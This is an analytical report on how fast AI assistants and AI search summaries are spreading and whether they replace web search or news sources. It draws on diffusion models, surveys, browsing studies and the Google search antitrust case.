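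AI search summaries reach more people than chatbots do. When asked whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60 percent of adults said yes, 30 percent said no and 10 percent weren't sure. A yes could mean reading one summary a year or ten a day, and those who weren't sure may not be able to tell a summary from other text on the page.

### The S-shaped curve

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people have the product, speeds up as it becomes familiar, and slows again when few people are left to win over. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

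N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the midpoint, when half of the eventual users have joined and growth is fastest. The number of users grows at a rate of rN(1 − N/K). Each user brings in others, but more and more of the people they talk to already use the product.

On this formula a product with no users would never gain any. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, dealt with this in a 1969 model of how households buy appliances for the first time. In the Bass model, users grow at this rate:

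(p + qN/K)(K − N)

K − N is the number of people who haven't joined yet. The first coefficient, p, is the chance that one of them joins in a given year without any influence from other users, for example after seeing an advertisement. The second, q, measures the influence of the people who have already joined. Starting from zero users, the model gives this curve:

N(t) = K(1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

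Suppose 100 landlords in a town will eventually use an assistant, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, close to the averages for past products. Landlords start joining at a rate of 3 a year. Once 50 have joined, the rate is (0.03 + 0.19) × 50, or 11 a year. Once 90 have joined, it falls below 4, because only ten landlords are left. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with r equal to q.

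An assistant that appears in WhatsApp has a high p, the Bass model's rate of adoption without influence from existing users, because people come across it whether or not a friend recommends it. The model counts everyone who has ever adopted, so its total can't fall, while a count of weekly users falls when people lose interest. Pew's old question about whether people had ever used a chatbot therefore fits the model better than its new one.

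The ceiling, K, is the hardest part to estimate. While N is far below K, the logistic curve is almost the same as exponential growth, Ke^(−rt₀) × e^(rt). K and the midpoint, t₀, appear only in the factor Ke^(−rt₀), so doubling K and moving t₀ later by (ln 2)/r produces nearly the same early curve. At a growth rate of 8 percent a month, that shift is less than nine months.

A logistic curve fitted to ChatGPT's user counts can put the ceiling too low. Only one such curve passes through the counts of 100 million in month 12, 900 million in month 39 and one billion in month 44. An analyst who fitted it in August 2026 would have estimated a ceiling of about 1.1 billion users, but OpenAI announced 1.2 billion the following month.

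Including the September count doesn't help us tell which growth curve is right, because every curve in the next table passes through 100 million users in month 12 and 1.2 billion in month 46.

| Ceiling | Midpoint | Curve's value for February 2026 | Curve's value for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | May 2026 | 860 million | 1.10 billion |
| 4 billion | August 2027 | 770 million | 1.07 billion |
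| 8 billion | August 2028 | 740 million | 1.05 billion |
| OpenAI's counts | – | 900 million | 1 billion |

The curve with the lowest ceiling fits best in February and worst in August. The opposite is true of the curve with the highest ceiling, which would include nearly everyone alive. By November 2027, the three curves are already a billion users apart.

American survey data have a similar problem. The share of adults who told Pew they used ChatGPT rose from 23 percent in early 2024 to 34 percent in early 2025 and 44 percent in February 2026. The only logistic curve that passes through all three figures has a ceiling of about 60 percent and a midpoint in late 2024. But if the last figure had been 45 percent, which is within the margin of error, the ceiling would be about 68 percent. Pew also changed the wording of the question between the last two surveys, which could easily have moved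 the figure by a point or more.

Non-users' plans also suggest a limit to growth, at least for a while. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20 percent of adults who don't use chatbots thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of them did and nobody stopped, use would rise from 49 to about 59 percent. But some of the reasons people gave for not using chatbots could change. Sixty percent named lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent privacy, 45 percent distrust of the answers and 29 percent not knowing how to use chatbots. A phone or car that came with an assistant already switched on would avoid the last problem, and a curve fitted to earlier data would not account for that.

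### Earlier technologies

By The News in Data's count, Facebook took 103 months to reach a billion users, Instagram 92, TikTok 49 and ChatGPT about 44. The comparison somewhat understates ChatGPT's speed, because its figure counts weekly users and the others mostly count monthly users. TikTok had more users than ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years, but it absorbed the users of another app, Musical.ly, in 2018.

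How long a service took to reach a billion users also depends on the starting date. AFP says Facebook took six years, possibly counting from 2006, when it opened to the general public. Counting from its launch at Harvard in February 2004 gives a longer figure.

AI assistants also arrived when more people were online. When Facebook passed a billion users in 2012, about 2.5 billion people were online, so it had reached roughly two in five of them. About 6 billion people are online now, and one in five use ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT has grown faster than Facebook did, but it has not yet reached as large a share of internet users.

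Older technologies spread even more slowly. Earlier Pew surveys found that 14 percent of American adults used the internet in 1995 and about half did in 2000. In 2011, four years after the first iPhone, 35 percent owned a smartphone. Chatbots reached 49 percent a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. But going online in the 1990s meant buying a computer and paying for a connection, and a smartphone cost hundreds of dollars. Anyone who already has a computer or smartphone can try a chatbot in a minute for free. Stopping is just as easy, so fast adoption is weaker evidence of a lasting habit than it was for the telephone or the personal computer.

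### Using an assistant and relying on one

Forty-nine percent of American adults use chatbots, including people who ask one a question every few months. Thirty-four percent use them at least several times a week, 24 percent daily, and 16 percent several times a day or more.

By the standard set earlier, an assistant is dominant in reach once a majority of people use it at least weekly to get information. Pew's answer "less often" covers both people who use a chatbot once a week and people who use one once a year, so weekly use in the United States in February 2026 was somewhere between 34 and 49 percent. At most 42 percent used chatbots weekly for information, which is short of a majority. ChatGPT's worldwide user count has risen by a third since then, and the American figure may have changed too.

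Paying for an assistant is a stronger sign of commitment than using it. In February ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews. By December it had more than 100 million paying users, so paying users seem to have increased faster than users as a whole. Still, only about one in twelve users pays. Alphabet claimed "significantly higher engagement per user" for Gemini in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, but gave no figure for daily use in its October 2026 results.

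Using an assistant often isn't the same as relying on it for information. A programmer may open ChatGPT forty times a day to fix code but learn everything else from newspapers and colleagues. A shop owner who rents out the apartment upstairs may ask it one question a year, about her tenant, and act on the answer without checking elsewhere. Pew would put her in the "less often" row, but she relies on it more than the programmer does, at least for tenancy law.

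One of Pew's questions comes closer to measuring the difference. Among chatbot users, 17 percent (about 8 percent of all adults) said chatbots help "a lot" with how informed they are, and 41 percent said "a little". People may misjudge how well informed they are, and the question doesn't cover what else they read. A better survey would include questions about what people last wanted to find out, where they looked first, and whether they checked the answer anywhere else.

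## How much searching and news reading has moved to assistants

Web browsing records show where people looked first, which surveys rarely record. Researchers can also use them to see whether people search less after they start using an assistant, and which sites they open next. Most of these records come from desktop computers, so they miss much of what people ask on their phones.

Suppose the shop owner wants to know who has to pay to fix her tenant's broken boiler. If she asks ChatGPT and doesn't open Google, the assistant has replaced a search. If she asks ChatGPT and then googles the boiler's model number and the housing ministry's page on repairs, the assistant has added to her searching. If she types the question into Google, as she always has, and reads the AI summary at the top, the search engine has done what the assistant would have done.

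If an assistant replaces Google, she has a new gatekeeper. If she uses both, she has two, and each gives her some chance of catching the other's mistakes. If Google absorbs the assistant's role by answering her question itself, it keeps its position and gains influence, because she reads its wording of the answer before the ministry's, or instead of it. ChatGPT's user count can't distinguish replacement from addition, and it doesn't measure absorption at all.

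### Browsing before and after people adopt an assistant

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of American browsing records. One comes from Comscore, which tracks the sites a large panel of people visit. The other comes from a browser extension that 308 people installed for a study that began in May 2025. The extension saved the full content of each page, so the researchers could read what people typed into Google and ChatGPT.

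Of the 308 people, 187 used an assistant. The researchers divided these users' browsing into sessions, starting a new one after any break of more than 30 minutes. Only about 8 percent of the browsing was in sessions that included an assistant. Most sessions involved a search engine, and few involved an assistant without one.

People also visited more sites when they used both an assistant and a search engine, averaging about 21 different sites per session, compared with 17 with search alone and 6 with an assistant alone. Gholami and colleagues conclude that assistants currently complement search.

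That conclusion depends on what counts as using the two together. The median search-only session lasted almost two hours, and mixed sessions lasted even longer. If someone asked ChatGPT to shorten an email at nine o'clock, kept browsing, and googled a train time at half past ten, that would count as one mixed session, even though she hadn't checked anything ChatGPT told her.

In some mixed sessions, people switched from one tool to the other and didn't go back. Sixty percent of those switches were from search to an assistant, which is slight evidence that assistants are replacing search.

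About a third of the conversations with assistants were requests to create something, such as text or code, which few people would have used a search engine for. The other two thirds were requests for information. Most of these were for an explanation and about a quarter were for a summary, while only 4 percent were for a simple fact. An assistant can therefore gain many users without taking an equal number of searches from Google.

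The 8 percent figure is probably too low for today. The people with the extension all used Chrome on Windows, and only 7 percent were under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most. The extension couldn't track use of phone apps. ChatGPT also had only about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, far fewer than now.

Gholami and colleagues used Comscore records to identify 4,394 people who started using an assistant between August 2023 and January 2024. They counted someone as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks of use. Because people started in different weeks, the researchers could compare those who had already started with those who had not. If everyone browsed more in November because of the holidays, for example, the increase would appear in both groups and cancel out.

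After people adopted an assistant, they visited more distinct websites each week, not counting search engines and assistants. The increase shrank over the following weeks but did not disappear. Searches also rose at first, then declined, though by the end of the 12 weeks the estimates were too imprecise to tell by how much.

The same pattern appears when the researchers compare different weeks for the same person. In a week with one visit to an assistant, a person made about 6.6 more visits to search engines and opened about 2.4 more sites than in a week with none.

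This doesn't mean that assistants make people explore more. A woman about to replace her boiler has a reason to try ChatGPT and to visit a dozen sites about boilers, many of which she would have visited anyway. Comparing her with people who adopt an assistant later doesn't solve the problem, because they may not have a boiler to replace yet. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as a description of what happened around the time of adoption.

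### Are later visits more concentrated?

The extension data also show where people went after asking a question. According to the paper's abstract, the traffic that follows the use of an assistant is "no more concentrated" than traffic from search. The results support this description rather than the introduction's stronger claim that the traffic is "systematically less concentrated".

Gholami and colleagues calculated an HHI, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the outside sites that people visited after a query. The table converts it to the usual scale of 0 to 10,000.

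| Visits that follow | Within five minutes | In the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| A question to an assistant | 6,390 | 6,340 |
| A search by someone who also uses assistants | 6,440 | 6,300 |
| A search by someone who doesn't | 6,740 | 6,540 |

Traffic after assistant use looks less concentrated mainly when compared with traffic after searches by people who don't use assistants, who may have different habits. It is fairer to compare assistants with search among assistant users only. In the first five minutes, their traffic after using an assistant scores 50 points lower on concentration than their traffic after a search, but over the whole session it scores 40 points higher. Differences that small mean little, especially since the paper gives no margins of error. Even the largest gap within five minutes, between scores of 6,390 and 6,740, amounts to an effective number of 1.6 sites rather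 than 1.5.

The scores seem to describe the few pages that one person opens after one question, which is why they are so high. They don't show whether a million people who ask the same question all end up at the same site. It also isn't clear whether the researchers counted websites or categories of website, because the text defines the index by website but a note under the results refers to categories. If they counted categories, two rival newspapers could count as one destination.

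The study finds that people opened an outside site within five minutes of 70 percent of their questions to an assistant, compared with 64 percent of their searches. The measure counts any visit to another site, whether or not the assistant linked to it, so it would include the shop owner checking a weather site after asking ChatGPT about the boiler. The higher figure is therefore not necessarily good news for publishers.

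### A slower decline in searching

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, also used Comscore's desktop records and counted people as adopters after three consecutive weeks of use, but found that assistants replaced some searches. They followed 2,041 households that took up an assistant between December 2022 and December 2023. Searches fell slowly, and from about 20 weeks after adoption they were more than 20 percent below their earlier level.

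The kinds of searches that declined fit this explanation. People made fewer searches for information, including searches phrased as questions, but just as many for a single brand name, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook. In 2023, assistants could answer questions, but they were a poor way to reach a website because almost none gave links.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of time. Gholami and colleagues stop measuring 12 weeks after adoption. Padilla and colleagues find a decline that passes 20 percent two months after that. Both results would be consistent with people searching more while they try out a new tool, then gradually less as they learn what it can do.

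The two studies also measure browsing differently. Gholami and colleagues count how many different sites a person visits, while Padilla and colleagues count how many pages a person loads. In the Padilla data, visits to the most popular sites held steady, but visits to smaller sites fell. Education sites and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lost visits, but Wikipedia and Reddit did not. A student who used to visit a homework site every evening, then stopped and opened three unfamiliar sites once each, would raise the number of different sites in the first study and add to the losses of small sites in the second.

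The longer study is better evidence on whether assistants eventually replace searches, but almost none of the assistants it covers could search the web. Most current ones can, which makes them a better substitute for Google and also lets them send people to other sites. Padilla and colleagues expect replacement to continue and perhaps increase. They found no fall in visits to news sites after people adopted assistants, but they point out that assistants could not supply current news at the time, so that result may no longer hold.

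A 20 percent drop in searching among people who adopt assistants means a smaller drop across all search engine users. If half of search engine users adopted an assistant and each searched 20 percent less, total searching would fall by 10 percent.

### An experiment with AI Overviews

It is hard to study absorption by watching people browse, because Google decides which searches get a summary. In the extension study by Gholami and colleagues, people opened about 17 sites in search sessions with an AI summary and 12 in sessions without one. But Google tends to show summaries for complicated questions, which lead people to visit more sites anyway, and sessions with more searches are more likely to include a summary. After adjusting for session length and the kinds of queries, the difference shrinks to about two sites.

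Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. In January 2026 they installed an extension that recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks, and that sorted them at random into three groups:

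- 396 people used Google as usual, with AI Overviews;
- 374 people used Google with the overviews hidden;
- 295 people got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every search.

In the group with hidden overviews, the extension deleted each overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It also recorded where an overview would have been, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups.

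| Searches that trigger an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to outside sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries therefore cut clicks to outside sites by about 38 percent. The two groups clicked about equally often, 0.63 and 0.66 times per search, on searches that would not have triggered a summary, where the extension changed nothing. The difference in the table is therefore very likely due to the summaries.

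The second row shows that 54 out of 100 such searches ended without a click even when there was no AI Overview. People may have found what they needed in the short extracts under the links, given up, or typed a better query. The AI Overview changed the outcome of about 18 searches in 100. That is a large loss for publishers, but many people already got their answers from Google's results page before Google added AI to it.

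People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Both groups made just under 100 searches per person in two weeks. Across all searches, with and without summaries, the ordinary group averaged 0.52 clicks per search and the group with hidden summaries averaged 0.64, a reduction of about 19 percent. If Google showed summaries for more searches and they had the same effect there, the overall reduction would approach 38 percent.

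Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. Clicks on the first ordinary result almost doubled when the extension hid a summary above it. When the summary was further down, hiding it made no difference. But Google may put summaries lower for different kinds of questions, so moving one down might not bring back the lost clicks.

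The effect was larger for people over 37 than for younger people, even though younger adults are much more likely to use chatbots. This fits the idea of absorption. People can read a summary without learning about a new product or opening an account, so summaries can reach those who would never have tried ChatGPT.

Hiding the summaries had no measurable effect on how people rated their searches. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and how easy information was to find. More than 95 percent of each group said they had noticed no change in the results page or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen see this as a sign that AI Overviews take visitors from publishers without much benefit to users.

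The ratings show that people didn't miss the summaries, but they are a crude measure of what people gained or lost. Someone who saves half a minute on a search may not remember it two weeks later, and the survey didn't test whether people found correct answers. For the source diversity argument, it would help to know whether the people who opened more sites learned anything that the summaries left out.

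The third group got AI Mode, a conversational program, in place of ordinary search results. Many uninstalled the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed clicked on outside sites 0.36 times per search, less often than either of the other groups, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They also rated their searches lower, at around 3 out of 5. The most annoyed people had left, so the true effects may differ, and Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. The experiment also forced people to use AI Mode for everything, including finding a site they already knew, while people who choose an assistant can save it for questions that suit it.

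### How many searches show a summary

In the experiment, AI Overviews appeared for about 42 percent of searches in January and February 2026. This is the most recent figure based on people's actual searches, although it covers only fairly active desktop users in the United States. Agarwal and Sen contrast it with 67 percent in a study that used a curated list of queries. People type many things into Google that don't need an explanation, such as the name of their bank, and a curated list is likely to include fewer of those.

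Britain's figure is lower and slightly older. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that about 30 percent of searches there showed an AI summary and that 53 percent of adults said they often saw one.

The same Ofcom research suggests that Google shows AI summaries in Britain about four times as often as people there visit ChatGPT. Google handles about 3 billion British searches a month, so if 30 percent of them show a summary, that is about 900 million summaries. ChatGPT had 1.8 billion British visits in the first eight months of 2025, or 225 million a month. The comparison is rough, because a visit to ChatGPT can include several questions and people can ignore a summary. ChatGPT's visits had also grown almost fivefold in a year, so the ratio may be quite different by now.

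British surveys also suggest that people are exploring the web less. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026) reports that the proportion of people who explore new websites fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in an annual survey. This does not necessarily contradict the American finding that people visit more sites after taking up an assistant. The American study follows individual adopters for 12 weeks, while the British one compares a whole population over a longer period, in which people may have changed their habits for reasons unrelated to AI.

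### News compared with other information

People use assistants much more for information in general than for news. The *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, based on surveys in six countries, found that 34 percent of people used generative AI weekly for any purpose, up from 18 percent a year before. It also found that looking for information had overtaken making text and images as the main use. Only 6 percent used AI to get news, up from 3 percent.

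The next edition covers nine countries, including Britain, the United States, France, Japan and Argentina. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38 percent of people there had used generative AI to get information in the past week, compared with 24 percent in 2025. If dominance in reach means weekly use by a majority, assistants are still 12 points short of it in these countries.

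In the Reuters Institute's larger survey, the share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent, but use varied widely by age. In the youngest group, 17 percent used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5 percent in the oldest. Use grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34, rising four points in a year.

Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. People there already get more of their news through social media and other platforms, so moving to a chatbot replaces one intermediary with another. Britain and the United States did not drive the increase.

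People who get news from chatbots tend to be those who follow the news most. The Reuters Institute found that 18 percent of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher at both ends of the political spectrum, where people are more interested in news. This pattern, along with the 1 percent who call AI their main source, suggests that typical users are adding chatbots to quite a few other sources rather than replacing them, and that chatbots get a small share of their attention.

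That may not last. In the same survey, 39 percent of people who use chatbots for news said they do so because chatbots are faster than other ways of getting it, and 24 percent said a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. The second group is only about 2 percent of everyone surveyed, but they are the most likely to drop other sources.

### Three ways to ask Americans about news

Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* is based on a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Two percent said they often got news from chatbots, 7 percent sometimes, 16 percent rarely and 75 percent never. Fewer than 1 percent preferred chatbots to other sources of news.

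The earlier estimate of how many Americans get news from chatbots is 25 percent if it includes people who rarely do so, and 9 percent if it doesn't. Pew's February 2026 survey, which asked about news as one of several uses for chatbots, found 13 percent. People who rarely get news this way may well have answered no, so the new figure doesn't show a decline from 25 percent or clearly show an increase from 9 percent.

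*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a survey Pew published on December 7, reports that this share has risen slightly since 2025. The number of people who use ChatGPT has grown far faster.

The age gap is smaller for news than for chatbot use in general. In August 2025, 12 percent of adults under 50 got news from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 6 percent of older adults. Many young people seem to use an assistant every day but still get their news elsewhere.

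In another Pew survey, described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, only 1 percent of American adults said they would turn first to a chatbot when news breaks, while 36 percent would turn to a news organization they prefer, 28 percent to a search engine and 19 percent to social media. In 2018, 54 percent chose a news organization and 15 percent a search engine. Fewer people now go to news organizations first, but so far search engines and social media have gained from this, not assistants.

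### What the 4 percent means

Publishers worry that people who get news from an assistant won't visit the sites that reported it. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of people say they always or often click through to the original source from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media.

The 4 percent who say they always or often click through are a share of everyone surveyed. Only 9 percent of people in these places get news from a chatbot, so about 44 percent of that group (4 divided by 9) say they always or often click through. Because the 4 and 9 percent figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37 to 53 percent.

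The gap between 4 and 19 percent doesn't show that chatbot users click less often than search users. If nearly five times as many people used search engines for news as used chatbots, the same gap would appear even if both groups clicked equally often. The share of everyone is still more useful to a publisher, because it is closer to the number of visits. That share is only 1 percent in Britain but 8 percent in South Korea, because South Koreans use chatbots for news more than people in most countries.

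These figures are also self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. Browsing records would be more reliable. The closest comparison is the Google experiment, where 28 percent of searches with an AI Overview led to a click, but that figure measures searches rather than people and covers every subject.

Of people who click through from a chatbot, 51 percent do so because they want more detail, compared with 59 percent of those who click through from search and 60 percent from social media. Chatbot users are more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out more about the source.

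### Trust and noticing mistakes

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 percent of people said they trust news from chatbots, while 37 percent said they trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was higher among people who use chatbots (44 percent) than among those who don't (17 percent). Good experiences may lead users to trust chatbots, or people who already trust them may be more likely to start using them. Countries where more people trust chatbots also have more people using them for news. This link is much weaker for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else.

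If use creates trust, new users will gradually check answers less often as assistants spread. But if people use assistants because they already trust them, the remaining non-users are the most sceptical people, and they will either stay away or check more.

In August 2025, the Pew Research Center found that a third of Americans who got news from chatbots had a hard time telling what was true, while 24 percent found it easy and 42 percent weren't sure. About half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Haner puts that share at 57 percent in the newer survey.

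An increase like this could mean that chatbots make more mistakes, that users have become better at spotting them, or that newer users are more critical. The surveys record only the errors people think they see. In 2025, 59 percent of users under 30 reported seeing inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36 percent of those 65 and older. Both groups use much the same products, so older users may miss errors that younger ones catch, or younger users may ask more questions and therefore see more errors.

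### News without choosing an assistant

People could also start getting news from AI without choosing to use a chatbot, as they already do with search answers. Ofcom's 2025 survey of news use found that six in ten British adults get news through an online intermediary, such as a social network, search engine or news aggregator, and 34 percent get it through Google's services. If Google stopped withholding AI Overviews from breaking stories, a third of British adults could start seeing AI-written news in services they already use.

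This has begun on a smaller scale. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a finding from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) that 20 percent of people across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. That is twice the 10 percent who use chatbots for news in the larger survey, although the two surveys cover different countries, and people can only report the summaries they recognized as AI.

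## What the history of web search shows about concentration

Web search is the closest precedent for AI assistants. People use it to get answers, pay nothing and can switch search engines in seconds, yet about 90 percent of searches go to Google.

When Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, people searched the web with AltaVista, Excite, Lycos, Yahoo and several others, and none of them dominated. In 2005 Google was still worried that Yahoo might replace it in Apple's Safari browser, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). By 2009, about eleven years after its founding, Google had 80 percent of American searches, and by 2020 it had 89.2 percent, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The effective number of search engines in the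 United States fell from about 1.5 to 1.25 over the same period. In late 2025 Negreiro still put Google's share at about 90 percent, with Microsoft's Bing at about 4 percent.

These figures compare search engines only with each other. If every search engine lost a tenth of its queries to ChatGPT, Google's share would stay the same.

Much of the evidence on why search became concentrated comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case the government brought in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The usual explanations for the concentration are better results, learning from users' clicks, payments to be the default search engine, the cost of building and maintaining an index of the web, and users' habits.

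### Better results

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them. Google's PageRank also counted links, so a page ranked higher if many other pages linked to it, especially popular ones. If this gave people better results, they would have switched to Google without anyone paying for the switch.

Quality is probably the best explanation for Google's early growth, because in 1998 the company had little money and few users to learn from. Some recent evidence also points to quality. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Apple has to pick what is best for its customers and that "today, that is still Google". He is not a neutral witness, because Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022, but Windows users received no such payment. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne points out in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* that Google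 still has 80 percent of searches on Windows devices, where Bing is the default.

By then, though, Google may have been better partly because it was bigger.

### Learning from clicks

Search engines use clicks to improve their results, and better results attract more users, who supply more clicks. Suppose a thousand landlords search for the new tenancy law, and most of them skip the first result and open the third. The search engine can then move the third result up for the next landlord. A rival with only 50 such searches has less evidence about which result to move up.

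The Justice Department's brief presents one side of the case but draws on the trial court's findings. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect.

More data may improve search results only slightly. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal records to estimate that Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing users click on a result, a common measure of relevance, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Each additional search helped less than the one before. The researchers describe this analysis as more speculative than the rest of their work.

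The estimate is for Bing, which already has a lot of data. The court found that even a small amount of data can make a meaningful difference to a search engine that has little. A lack of click data may therefore be a bigger obstacle for newcomers than for Bing.

### Paid defaults

A default search engine is the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes it. Many people don't know they have one. Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default. By 2021 these payments came to $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Another 20 percent went through user-downloaded copies of Google's Chrome browser, where Google is also the default.

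In 2009 and again in 2012, Apple asked Google to let it choose another default search engine and still receive its share of the revenue. Google refused. The court found that Google's payments also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install Chrome and put Google's search box on the home screen.

Google already had 80 percent of American searches in 2009, two years after the first iPhone, so deals with phone makers can't explain most of its rise. The deals better explain why no rival caught up afterwards. Mehta's ruling fits this, since it concerns how Google kept its monopoly, and he did not consider the contracts the only reason.

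### The cost of an index

A search engine searches an index, a huge collection of pages that it has copied in advance, rather than the live web. Omidyar Network (2020) put Google's index at 500 to 600 billion pages. Much of the cost of building an index is the same for a thousand users as for a billion, so the biggest company pays the least per search.

The failure of Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, suggests that reaching users was a bigger obstacle than raising money. Neeva raised enough to build its own index, which could answer 60 percent of searches. But it couldn't get a good position on phones and browsers, and it closed within four years of launching. The court found that investors treated search as a "no fly zone" because even an excellent search engine could not make money without a way to reach users.

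### Habit, tested with money

People may stay with Google because they prefer it, have never tried anything else, or never think about the choice. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate these reasons. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users through the same survey site that Agarwal and Sen used, and tracked their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96 percent used Google for most searches. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three other groups.

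| Group | What the researchers did with Google users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | No change |
| Active Choice | Asked them to choose a default and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch Bonus | Paid most of them $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | 58% accepted the $10, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Default Change | Paid them $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was 46% after two months |

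Only 1.2 percent of Google users in the Active Choice group switched, so hardly any had been staying with Google just because leaving was inconvenient. Bing users were more likely to switch, and 14 percent of them moved to Google when they had to choose.

After two weeks with Bing, a third of the people who had taken the $10 kept Bing when the payments ended and they had a free choice. Only 58 percent had taken the money, so those who kept Bing were about 19 percent of everyone who received the offer. This is the fairer figure to compare with 1.2 percent, because people who strongly preferred Google would have turned the money down. Of those who kept Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

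The other two thirds of those who switched went back to Google. They had used both, and changing back took little effort, so this is good evidence that many people prefer Google.

Nobody asked the Default Change group to choose again. Two weeks after they switched, Bing's share among them was still 60 percent, compared with 33 percent in the group that had to choose. The groups aren't identical, because more people accepted the two-day offer, but such a large gap suggests many people left the setting alone. Among those still using Bing at the end, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

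Habit in the everyday sense therefore includes both inattention, which the researchers estimate affected about 34 percent of users, and a low opinion of a product that people have hardly used. The effort of changing a setting, which economists call a switching cost, was negligible.

Allcott and colleagues then modeled the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing. If everyone paid attention and judged both search engines correctly, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent, but Google would still have 76 percent, for an HHI of about 6,350. Most of Google's desktop lead therefore seems to come from people preferring it as it is now. The model can't show how good Bing would be today if it had had more users for the past twenty years.

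The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they paid. These people noticed that the results were worse and rated Bing lower. But Bing's share fell by only about 3 points, which is within the margin of error, though the true drop could be as large as 9. Google's internal experiments similarly suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. The argument that diverse sources limit harm relies on people turning elsewhere when a source lets them down. If assistants are like search engines in this respect, one that got worse might keep most of its users for some time, even if they noticed.

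The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. Participants were richer and better educated than average, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

### What the American court ordered

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. The judgment lasts six years, and its main terms are these:

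- Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app;
- it may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change defaults every year;
- it must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of part of its index, along with some data on how people use its search engine;
- it must supply them with search results and text ads for five years, so that they can compete while they build their own systems.

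The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also refused to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, although he accepted that a ban could help restore competition. If Google stopped paying, Apple, Samsung and others might keep it as the default anyway and receive nothing, while Google saved billions. Smaller companies such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, might not survive without the payments.

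He cited an earlier version of the Allcott study on this point. In the 2026 version, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave the average person worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would not get around to switching back. The researchers suggest making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose once they have tried it. In their model, this cuts Google's share by 15 points and leaves people about as well off as before.

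According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, no witness in the first trial said that AI products would soon threaten search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made them the central issue. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Mehta found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines but could become a threat to Google. He therefore applied the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini and allowed AI companies to apply for Google's data. He was also more willing to let the payments continue because AI companies had raised so much money that they might be able to compete with Google for defaults.

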